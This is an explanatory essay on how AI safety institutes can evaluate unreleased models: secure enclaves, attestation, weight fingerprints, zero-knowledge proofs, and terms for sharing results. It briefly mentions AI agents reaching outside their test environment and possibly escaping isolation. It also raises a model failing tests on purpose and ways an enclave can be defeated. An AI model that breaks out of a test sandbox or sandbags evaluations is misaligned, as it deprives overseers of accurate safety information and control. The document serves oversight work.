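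Isolation makes a remote break-in much harder, and it would have stopped AISI's agents from reaching strangers on the internet in July. It does little to protect the developer from its host, because an administrator could copy a one-terabyte file onto a disk smaller than a phone without the developer finding out. The government might also use the model for its own operations. If the developer accepts these risks, officials can run classified tests without showing it the questions.

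The remaining option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer loads its weights and the institute submits its questions, and neither sees the other's input.

| Where the weights are | Who has to trust whom | What someone could steal | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The institute trusts the developer to load the right model and leave the test questions alone | Visitors could leave with knowledge of the design; the developer's staff could copy the questions | Anything the developer permits, while the visit lasts |
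| Isolated government facility | The developer trusts the facility's staff and the government's intentions | The whole file, and with it unlimited use of the model | Almost anything, including classified tests |
| Secure enclave on shared hardware | Both sides trust the chip makers, the software they have reviewed and whoever guards the machine | If the enclave works, only what the approved results contain; if it fails, the weights and the questions | Tests that both sides approved beforehand |

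### An enclave test, step by step

The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign reports about itself. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The processor also creates a new key whenever an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

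Suppose AISI and a developer want to test an unreleased model in an enclave. The procedure Trask, Messing and colleagues describe would go roughly as follows.

1. **They agree on the code.** The developer brings the program that runs the model, and AISI brings the program that asks the questions and scores the answers. The developer can supply a mock model, which accepts the same inputs but returns made-up answers, so that AISI can write its program without seeing the real one.
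2. **One of them starts the enclave.** That side rents the machine and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special privileges.
3. **The chip attests to the software.** As each layer of software loads, the system computes a fingerprint of it, and the chip signs the full list. AISI and the developer each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. The signed report also contains a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
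4. **The weights and the questions enter.** The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the machine's operator cannot read what passes through.
5. **Both sides approve the run.** They review the code that has arrived, and the enclave runs it only after both have agreed.
6. **The result leaves.** The enclave sends it to whoever the two sides chose in advance, and then shuts down.

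AISI can interpret the fingerprints in step 3 only if it knows which software produces them. The designers' solution is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the public source code and get exactly the same file. Huawei's build process did not allow this.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The developer's program could reveal how it designed the model, and AISI's scoring method could reveal what worries the British government. Under the proposal, each side can black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, which have no way to send data over a network. This lets AISI approve the developer's code without reading the hidden parts, because they cannot send AISI's questions elsewhere.

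This check limits what hidden code can do but not what it writes into the approved result. A dishonest tester could have a scoring program output pieces of the weights and label them as scores, so the developer should also fix the size and format of the result. If the test has 100 questions and the enclave releases only a pass or fail for each, at most 100 bits can leave. The enclave then works much like an information barrier, and testers cannot follow up on a strange answer. Releasing full answers would let them do so, but they could also use those answers for anything the model is good at.

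### What have the pilots shown?

Staff from AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined ran the first pilot in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of AISI's secret test. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

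The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent nearly all the remaining time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture, which made no difference for GPT-2 but would matter a great deal for an unreleased model.

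In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let AVERI, an American non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from AILuminate, a safety test that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The enclave used one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the same model with its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

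The pilot showed that two organisations could use real secrets in an enclave, but none of the partners published a safety score for Gemini, so outsiders cannot judge whether the test was any good. Google had also made the model generally available in July 2025, a year earlier.

The hardware used for an enclave test can give a clue to the model's size. An H100 of this type has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Google loaded the weights uncompressed. If each weight took two bytes and all of them had to fit on the chip at once, the model has fewer than 40 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips.

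Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 pilot fell short of the design. Gemini's program relied on Google's own software components, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or have it all checked against the agreed list, and it accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build used Google's private signing keys.

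Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions, so AVERI had to trust it more than the design intends. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That claim is too strong for this set-up, although there is no sign that Google tried to look.

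An independent attestation service or another company's cloud would help. But using another company's cloud would require Google to send its weights to a competitor's data centre, which it did not have to do in the pilot. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would trust an enclave on someone else's hardware.

#### Looking inside a model in an enclave

The Gemini test used only questions and answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried the harder task of examining a model's internals inside an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips and recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave made this work take 33.4 percent longer, and that it added 6.7 percent when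 the model ran normally without the recording tool. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and has an interest in good results.

The difference comes from the connection between the machine's main processor and its AI chips. The enclave encrypts traffic on that connection, but the AI chips still calculate at almost full speed. Normally the main processor can start all the operations for a token with a single instruction. The recording tool disables this shortcut, so the main processor must send hundreds of separate instructions over the encrypted connection for each token.

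The recording tool adds more time than the enclave does. In other timings from the same project, an ordinary run outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Turning on the recording tool raised that to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave raised it to 2.168. Testing the internals in an enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, though most of the slowdown would occur on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could recover some of the lost time.

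GLM-5.1's weights are public, so this experiment put no secrets at risk. It does show that model size is no longer an obstacle in itself, at least for models that fit on eight chips. For larger models, institutes would need enclaves that span several machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next goal.

### How an enclave can fail

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the makers of AI enclaves have accepted weaker protection against people with physical access to the machine in exchange for speed. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in memory, explains that someone with physical access to an AI chip may be able to read the weights from its memory even when the enclave's protection is on. The main processor's memory is encrypted, but the weights sit unencrypted on the AI chip.

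The enclave still needs a locked building, and it matters who controls access to it. A developer that fears theft by the institute should not agree to an enclave on the institute's premises, and the institute has the same reason to avoid the developer's. A well-guarded commercial data centre may suit both, but they would also have to trust its owner.

The secret numbers inside the chips are another weak point. Someone who extracted them from one processor could forge its signature and pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong and send its weights to that computer, where the attacker could copy them.

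An attacker may also learn things without reading the memory by using a side channel, such as how long operations take. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that large groups of chips could leak details of a model through the timing of messages between them. A test on one H100 could not have revealed that problem.

Ordinary software mistakes can also undo the protection. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI privately. In one, the system loaded settings files after taking the fingerprint of its software, so a dishonest employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used a settings file to add harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how WhatsApp fixed such problems. An AI institute's enclave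 could easily have the same problem, since it would also receive files after its software had loaded.

When researchers find a flaw, users can stop accepting reports from the affected version of the software. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety tests in enclaves, includes this measure. It protects later tests but cannot bring back weights that have already leaked.

#### What it costs to run

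The computing slowdown is a smaller obstacle than the time lawyers and engineers spend on agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. GLM-5.1's slowdown of 6.7 percent suggests that the effect does not simply disappear as models grow, perhaps because a model of that size has to run on several chips.

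Everyone involved may also have to be available at the same time, which Charnock and colleagues count among the practical burdens of enclaves, based on the 2024 pilot. If each new piece of test code took 27 minutes to approve, as it did in the pilot, an institute that revised its test 20 times would need nine hours of joint calls, which would be hard to arrange between London and San Francisco. Approving one flexible program that let testers send any questions they liked, up to a fixed limit, would reduce the number of calls, but the developer would then know much less about what it had agreed to.

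### Is the tested model the released one?

A fingerprint of the weights, also called a hash, can show whether the model that an institute tested in March is the one the public gets in June. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the H gives a completely different string, which begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint, or to recover the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer can publish it safely.

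Suppose AISI tests a model in an enclave in March, using a program that both sides approved and that computes the fingerprint of the weights as they load. The signed result records that the model whose fingerprint begins 2cf24dba helped with 12 of 100 dangerous requests. In June the developer releases the model and serves it to customers from enclaves that report the fingerprint in the same way. AISI can then request the fingerprint from one of these enclaves. If all 64 characters match, the weights are the same as the ones it tested, whereas a fingerprint beginning 185f8db3 would show that somebody had changed them.

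The program must be written to compute this fingerprint, because ordinary attestation covers the software that starts the enclave, and the weights are loaded afterwards, much like WhatsApp's settings files. The comparison also requires trustworthy hardware at both ends. If the developer serves customers from ordinary servers and announces the fingerprint 2cf24dba, AISI again has to trust the developer's claim.

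The fingerprints may not match even if the developer acted in good faith. Developers often compress the weights before release to make the model run faster. This changes the fingerprint completely, though the model may behave almost as before. The developer would have to explain the difference, and AISI might have to repeat part of its test.

#### What the fingerprint leaves out

A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same, and Hurel and colleagues note that one model can underlie systems with different risks. Suppose the developer's standing instructions in March were to refuse requests for hacking tools, but in June they are to help anyone who claims to be a security professional. The fingerprint still begins 2cf24dba, yet the model now helps with 40 of the 100 requests instead of 12. Switching off a safety filter could also raise that number without changing the fingerprint,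 because the filter is a separate program.

The remedy is to fingerprint those parts as well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. The record links the result to fingerprints of the model, the scoring rules and the application. The paper also reports that a Microsoft service already publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it may run. An AI institute could ask for separate fingerprints of the weights, the instructions and each filter to see which had changed.

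But a developer may adjust its filters every week. The institute could see from a new fingerprint that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered, and it could not repeat its tests every time.

A signed record also doesn't show that the test was a good one. Bicakci claims only that attestation shows which model and rules handled an input, not that the judgement was sound. A chip will sign the result of ten careless attempts just as it will sign the result of 200 careful ones. It will also sign a test of a weaker model that the developer supplied in place of its best, which is the dummy-warhead problem again. A later comparison would expose the switch only if the developer released the better model instead of keeping it for its own use.

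### Could mathematics replace the trusted chip?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer would first publish the fingerprint of its weights. When AISI submitted a question, the developer would run the model on its own servers and return the answer with a proof that weights matching that fingerprint had produced it. AISI could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

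A zero-knowledge proof of this kind stops the developer from substituting another model, without requiring AISI to trust a chip maker. Stolen chip keys would not help the developer fake an answer, and the weights would never leave its servers. AISI could check the proof months later, so the two sides would not have to be online together. However, the proof does not keep the test secret, because the developer has to see each question to run the model on it.

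The main obstacle is the computing needed to make each proof. Bicakci calls it "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters and sees such proofs as a medium- to long-term prospect, but gives no measurements. Even one extra second per token would add about 19 months of computing on a single machine to a test with 50 million output tokens.

AISI could reduce the number of proofs needed by checking a sample. The developer would first commit to all its answers, and AISI would then pick 60 at random and demand proofs for those. If the developer had used a different model for 5 percent of the answers, AISI would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. With so few proofs, the method might become practical for large models sooner than Bicakci expects, though each proof would still require heavy computation.

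Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would also hide the questions from the developer. Bicakci judges it several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

### What could an institute use today?

| Device | Furthest known use | Readiness for an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the developer's premises | Six-day investigation of an incident at OpenAI | In use for investigations; could extend to tests of internals without new technology |
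| Weights in a government facility | o3 at Los Alamos, for research | In use, but with no public example of a safety test |
| Enclave for questions and answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret questions | Piloted on a released model |
| Enclave for tests of internals | GLM-5.1, with AISI's recording tool | Piloted on an open model |
| Attested fingerprint of the weights | Commercial services that attest to the model they run | The parts exist, but no institute is known to have matched a tested closed model to its release this way |
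| Zero-knowledge proof | Selected smaller neural networks | On paper for the largest models |

An institute that had to examine the internals of an unreleased model next month would do best to work at the developer's site. The developer would see its questions, but escorts and locked rooms are familiar security measures, and no copy of the weights would leave the building. An enclave is more promising for tests that must stay secret from the developer, if both sides can accept a fixed set of questions and a model small enough to run on the available machines.

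Enclaves may improve quickly because banks and messaging services want them for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses using them to protect customers' data and the company's model weights, so a developer might one day serve its models from enclaves anyway. CAISI's research with OpenMined will use PySyft, the software behind the 2024 and 2026 pilots, and NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. The most useful next pilot would put an unreleased model in a data centre that neither the developer nor the institute controls, since nobody has shown publicly that a developer would agree to that.

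## When should a foreign institute receive a report, a test run on its behalf, or access of its own?

Suppose most waterworks in country B use the same controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves and sets how much chlorine goes into the water. A developer in country A has a new model that is good at hacking, which it plans to release in eight weeks. Country B's AI institute (Institute B) wants to know whether the model can break into the controller. Its counterpart in country A (Institute A) has already tested the model.

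Institute B has built a replica of a waterworks for this kind of test. It copies the real network and includes a controller flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed, so an attacker could learn a lot from it. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* cites access to national security information as one reason national institutes can be useful testers, but that information also makes their tests hard to share.

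### Four ways to get an answer

Institute B could ask for Institute A's existing report. It would arrive within days without Institute B sharing any secrets, although Institute A would learn which controller Institute B was worried about. If the report describes a successful attack on that controller, Institute B can start protecting the waterworks immediately. But Institute A may have tested power stations instead, or tried to attack the controller twice and given up.

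Institute B could instead send its replica to Institute A and ask for a test. This would answer the right question without giving anyone new access to the model. However, Institute A's government would then have a plan of country B's waterworks and an unfixed way into them.

The AI institutes' joint tests have worked somewhat like this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each institute did in three of them. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran them and scored the results with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya had contributed.

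Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks and setting the rules of a test. In the waterworks case, Institute A's scoring program might count an attack as successful only if the plant shuts down, while Institute B might be more worried about an attack that changes the chlorine reading without anyone noticing. Institute B should therefore send its own scoring rules along with the replica and specify the number of attempts.

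It can also include a replica with an obvious weakness, such as a factory password. If the model fails to break into that one, Institute A has probably set up the test badly or used the wrong model.

A better arrangement would be for Institute B to keep the replica on its own machines and let Institute A's agent attack it over a dedicated connection. Institute B could then record every command the agent sent, and Institute A would see only what the agent discovered. The connection would have to reach only the replica, given what AISI's agents did with open internet access in July 2026.

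Even then, Institute B could confirm a success but not a failure. A model that succeeds 14 percent of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. With 300 attempts, the same would be true of a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time. More attempts would not help if Institute A used a poor method.

If Institute B queries the model remotely, it can choose the test method and change it. For example, if the model got into the network but stopped because it lacked the controller's commands, Institute B's engineers could give it the manual and try again that afternoon. But they would be sending details of the replica to the developer's servers, and they might not get access in time. ENISA waited three months for access to Mythos 5, longer than the eight weeks available here.

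Examining the weights would help if Institute B suspected the model of failing tests on purpose. With its own copy, Institute B could keep the test secret and repeat it at any time, but someone could steal the weights from the institute. Testing at the developer's premises would make the weights safer but the test harder to keep secret. An enclave like the one Trask and colleagues describe could protect both the weights and the test, although the published pilots used models that were already public.

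The table scores the four options for this case. The times are rough guesses.

| Route | Institute B's independence | Exposure of the model | Exposure of Institute B's test | Speed | Ability to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A sends its report | Low | Low: a leak reveals abilities and perhaps methods | Very low | Days | Low |
| Institute A runs Institute B's test | Partial | Low, or medium if Institute B records the commands | High, or medium if Institute B hosts the replica | Two to four weeks | Medium: Institute B can confirm successes but not failures |
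| Institute B queries the model | High while the log-in works | Medium: a thief could use the model until somebody noticed | Medium to high, depending on the developer's logs | One to three months to arrange, then hours for each new question | High |
| Institute B examines the weights | Highest with its own copy | Very high with a copy; medium on the developer's premises | Low on its own machines; high on the developer's | Months | Highest |

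In Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African evaluation projects, people who designed a test without controlling the resources to run it had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But the finding fairly describes Institute B's position if B sends a replica to Institute A and waits for the score.

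### What should Institute A be willing to share?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a three-tier scheme for deciding what the two institutes should give their international network. For any material that would be useful to share, an official asks whether it might contain a company's sensitive information, and whether a leak might help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. The answers determine the material's tier.

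| Tier | What it contains | Example from the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Lessons on running an institute, testing standards and software, definitions of AI incidents | Software for building a replica |
| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Early research, capability forecasts, detailed testing methods, and results shared after a model's release | How Institute A got the model to attack a controller |
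| "High trust", not to share by default | Results shared before release, access before release, weights and other company secrets, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Institute A's report, a log-in or a copy of the weights |

Thurnherr accepts that an institute might share "high trust" material with a particular ally. Institute A could therefore send its report to Institute B without sending it to the whole network.

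For this purpose, the scheme's main weakness is that its top tier treats a report and a log-in alike. If Institute B's copy of the report leaks, readers learn that the model can attack controllers, whereas a leaked log-in would let them use the model to carry out such attacks. Thurnherr recognises that the categories are broad and suggests that future work divide them.

#### Why results are sensitive

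A report is still worth protecting. If it gives the test dates and describes the tested version as the final candidate, a rival that reads it can guess that the launch is a few weeks away and bring its own launch forward.

The score may reveal a commercial lead. Suppose the new model broke into the controller in 11 of 50 attempts, and the best public model succeeded in two. A rival that saw these scores would learn how far behind it is, and that further work on hacking ability is likely to succeed. Thurnherr warns that leaked results can point competitors and criminals towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

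The details may also be dangerous. A transcript of a successful attack shows which flaw the model used, and an attacker could repeat the steps by hand or give them to a weaker model. Even the name of the controller helps attackers, because they then know where to look.

If an institute shares too much, developers that take part voluntarily may stop giving it information. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's reputation may suffer if worrying behaviour becomes public. Institute A therefore has its own interest in being careful about what it shares, even with a friendly government.

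#### A summary, a score and a transcript

Institute A can choose how much of a result to send. It might send a summary stating that the model can break into some industrial controllers with little human help. That would justify a general warning to the waterworks, but their engineers would not know what to fix.

A score of 11 out of 50 on the named controller is more useful. Institute B still does not know how the model got in, but it can compare the score with other models' scores and judge how urgent the problem is, especially if it also knows what tools the model had and how long each attempt lasted.

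A full transcript contains every command and reply. With it, Institute B's engineers could find the flaw, fix it and repeat the attack to check the repair. They could also notice mistakes in Institute A's test. But it is also the most dangerous version to leak, and it may contain passwords or parts of the developer's instructions.

Institute A could send a report with more detail than the score but less than the transcript. Suppose an attack on the waterworks takes nine steps. Two models might both score zero, even though one never gets into the network and the other reaches the eighth step every time. If Institute A sent a list of how far each attempt got, without the commands, Institute B would learn that the second model had nearly succeeded, and anyone who stole the list would learn little about how to copy the attack.

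Developers make similar choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability reports without the sensitive details. Most Anthropic staff would also get summaries, with highly sensitive passages removed. The study scored the policy 90 percent for sharing results but 50 percent for outside replication, because the policy did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

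### How well did Thurnherr's scheme fit 2026?

The scheme was right about testing standards, the least sensitive material. The institutes had little trouble agreeing to share them, and their network published guidance in 2026.

It fits Mythos Preview less well. Anthropic gave that model to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI also had access, and in April it published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks. The public could not use the model, so under a strict reading of the scheme AISI had published "high trust" results. But Anthropic had already announced the model, so AISI was not revealing its existence or launch date.

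The scheme treats every model as either released or unreleased, but developers now often release a model to selected partners first. A better test might be whether the developer has already made public the specific fact that an institute wants to share.

Publishing the evaluation also had the benefits Thurnherr hoped for. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A country that wanted to know roughly how dangerous Mythos was could read AISI's findings without asking Anthropic for anything.

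The scheme also assumed that Britain and the United States would both be insiders, deciding what to pass to everyone else. In September 2026 Britain briefly became an outsider when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. Thurnherr had warned that the two institutes might lose their advantage and that the scheme would need frequent changes. But the scheme mainly addressed how to keep the developers' trust, and in this case the obstacle was a request from their government.

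#### Newer proposals

In June 2026, G7 leaders considered sharing access more widely by letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). At the end of the summit, the leaders promised closer coordination on AI, but the scheme was still only under discussion (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The G7 has no formal powers (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*), so the United States would have to put any such scheme into effect.

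In late August, security ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), does not define "timely" or name the bodies that would get access. Less than a week later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

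Institute A needs to classify both recipients, as these proposals do, and material, as Thurnherr does. It might give Institute B a transcript but not a copy of the weights, and give a less secure institute only a summary.

Applicants would also benefit from knowing what "trusted" means. The American executive order of June 2026 uses the term "trusted partners" without public criteria for who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. The proposal mainly concerns companies that run critical infrastructure, but an institute could use similar criteria to learn what it must improve before requesting its own access.

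### What would an access agreement have to cover?

If Institute B does get a log-in, a promise to keep information confidential will not be enough. The table contains draft terms for the waterworks test. Hurel and colleagues recommend many similar controls but don't identify which are already in use, so the last column also draws on examples from other agreements.

| Subject | Draft term | In use or proposed? |
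|---|---|---|
| Named users | Only the people on an agreed list may use the account. The developer must answer a request to add someone within two working days. | In use for Huawei's source code, which only vetted staff could examine. Hurel and colleagues propose vetting for AI evaluators. |
| Permitted uses | Institute B may use the model only against its replica. | In use in OpenAI's published contract terms, which limit evaluators to the agreed job. |
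| Training | Institute B may not train another model on the outputs. | Proposed by Hurel and colleagues, as a ban on collecting data for distillation. |
| Onward sharing | Institute B needs the developer's written consent before giving anyone else access or transcripts, including other parts of its own government. | In use for documents: New York's bank supervisor requires consent, and EMA must tell the FDA when it passes on trade secrets. |
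| Deletion | Institute B deletes its outputs within 30 days of the test, apart from one sealed copy that supports its findings. | In use in the EU AI Act for confidential data. Hurel and colleagues propose it for evaluators. |
| Breach notice | Institute B reports a suspected leak, or an agent acting outside the test, within 24 hours. | In use for leaks of the FDA's files. Hurel and colleagues propose notification for evaluators. |
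| Liability | Institute B pays for damage to outsiders if it breaks the isolation rules. The developer pays if it supplied the wrong version of the model. | Proposed here. Hurel and colleagues suggest only waivers and legal protection for research in good faith. |
| Departing staff | Institute B closes a tester's account on the day they resign. The tester may not help train a competing model until this one is released, or for six months if that is sooner, and stays on full pay. | Proposed here. Hurel and colleagues suggest offboarding procedures and "IP non-compete clauses". |

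Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. Some of the procedural controls require work after a test ends, such as going through a termination checklist.

#### Warning the waterworks

The ban on onward sharing could keep a finding from the people who most need it. If Institute B found that the model can turn off the chlorine, the draft term would require it to get the developer's consent before showing the transcript to the waterworks.

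The agreement should therefore let Institute B warn operators and the controller's manufacturer about the flaw immediately, as long as the warning does not mention the model. Hurel and colleagues also propose that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. That would give the developer time to add safeguards before release, but Institute B should not have to wait for the developer's reply before warning operators and the manufacturer.

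Institute B may also want to complain if the developer gives it too little access. In *Model access for third parties*, a forum discussion, someone who develops evaluation methods guessed that their group would wait until an unannounced model was released before complaining publicly. The agreement could let Institute B complain to its own government immediately, without telling the public about the model.

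#### Who pays, and who may leave

A waiver between Institute B and the developer keeps them from suing each other. It doesn't cover damage an agent does to a stranger's computer, because the stranger never signed it. It makes sense to hold responsible whichever side could have prevented that damage. For example, Institute B should pay for the damage if it connected the replica to the internet by mistake.

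If the agent escapes through a flaw that neither side knew about, the two sides might split the cost. Courts in country A may be unwilling to hear a claim against Institute B because it is part of a foreign government, so the agreement should name an arbitrator for such disputes.

Information is hard to protect when staff leave because nobody can delete what they remember. A tester who joins a rival might know the new model's scores, its weak points and how the developer's safeguards work. Hurel and colleagues do not explain what they mean by "IP non-compete clauses", which could bind a whole organisation rather than its former employees.

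A long ban on working for competitors would make it harder for Institute B to hire good people, since many of their best job options are at AI developers. California, where several of the main developers are based, also does not enforce most non-compete agreements. A short period of paid leave is fairer and should be enough to protect secrets such as a launch date, which lose their value once the model is released. A lasting duty of confidentiality would be better than a job ban for protecting ways around the safeguards, which may also work on later models.

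### Is it safe for Institute B to rely on Institute A?

Institute A belongs to a government with its own interests. If country A's intelligence service wants to use the flaw in the controller, it has a reason to keep the flaw out of the report. If Institute B sends its replica, the service may first learn of the flaw from that replica.

A foreign institute that receives only a conclusion cannot judge the method behind it, and the American testing framework shows why this might worry the institute. The director of the NSA both sets the standard for which models need special scrutiny and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists article argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch errors, and proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the work. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing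 Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Allies may have been told more in private.

Stan reported that when the White House asked to test new models before AISI, an official said this was "because they're American companies". If country A takes the same attitude, Institute B will get a report when country A chooses, possibly after the release.

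A log-in would reduce this dependence but not end it, because country A could order the developer to cancel the log-in. Uppsala University (2026) describes a more ambitious solution, in which several countries develop AI together and guarantee every member access to the resulting models. That might give country B a model it could always test, but it would not help Institute B find out what the model in country A could do to country B's waterworks in eight weeks' time.

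The best reply to the dependence argument is that every institute with access is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose ten institutes get log-ins. Nine each have a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, and the tenth, which has poor security, has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.9), or about 18 percent. Without the tenth institute, it would be about 9 percent. So which institutes get access matters more than how many do, and Institute A would be right to ask about Institute B's security before supporting its request.

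The reply is weaker when a developer has already shared its model widely. At least 52 organisations could use Mythos Preview. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 41 percent, and adding one equally careful institute would raise it by only about half a percentage point. But that institute might want a version without safeguards, which would do more harm if it leaked. Each new tester also takes up the developer's staff time, as Charnock and colleagues note.

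In the waterworks case, Institute B should first ask for the report. If the model broke into the controller, Institute B doesn't need to repeat the attack and should spend the eight weeks fixing the flaw. It should also spend them that way if it would fix the flaw whether or not the model broke in.

If the report does not settle the matter, Institute B could host the replica and ask Institute A to attack it a few hundred times. Institute B would not have to hand over the replica and could probably get a result before the release.

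Institute B's own log-in is worth the trouble if the institute would act on a negative answer, for example by leaving the old controllers in place for another five years. It would then be relying on a failure, which is the hardest result to check from outside. If it cannot get a log-in in time, it could ask the developer for a version without safeguards soon after the launch, when the release date and the model's lead are no longer secret. The waterworks would have no answer until then, so they should at least change their passwords.
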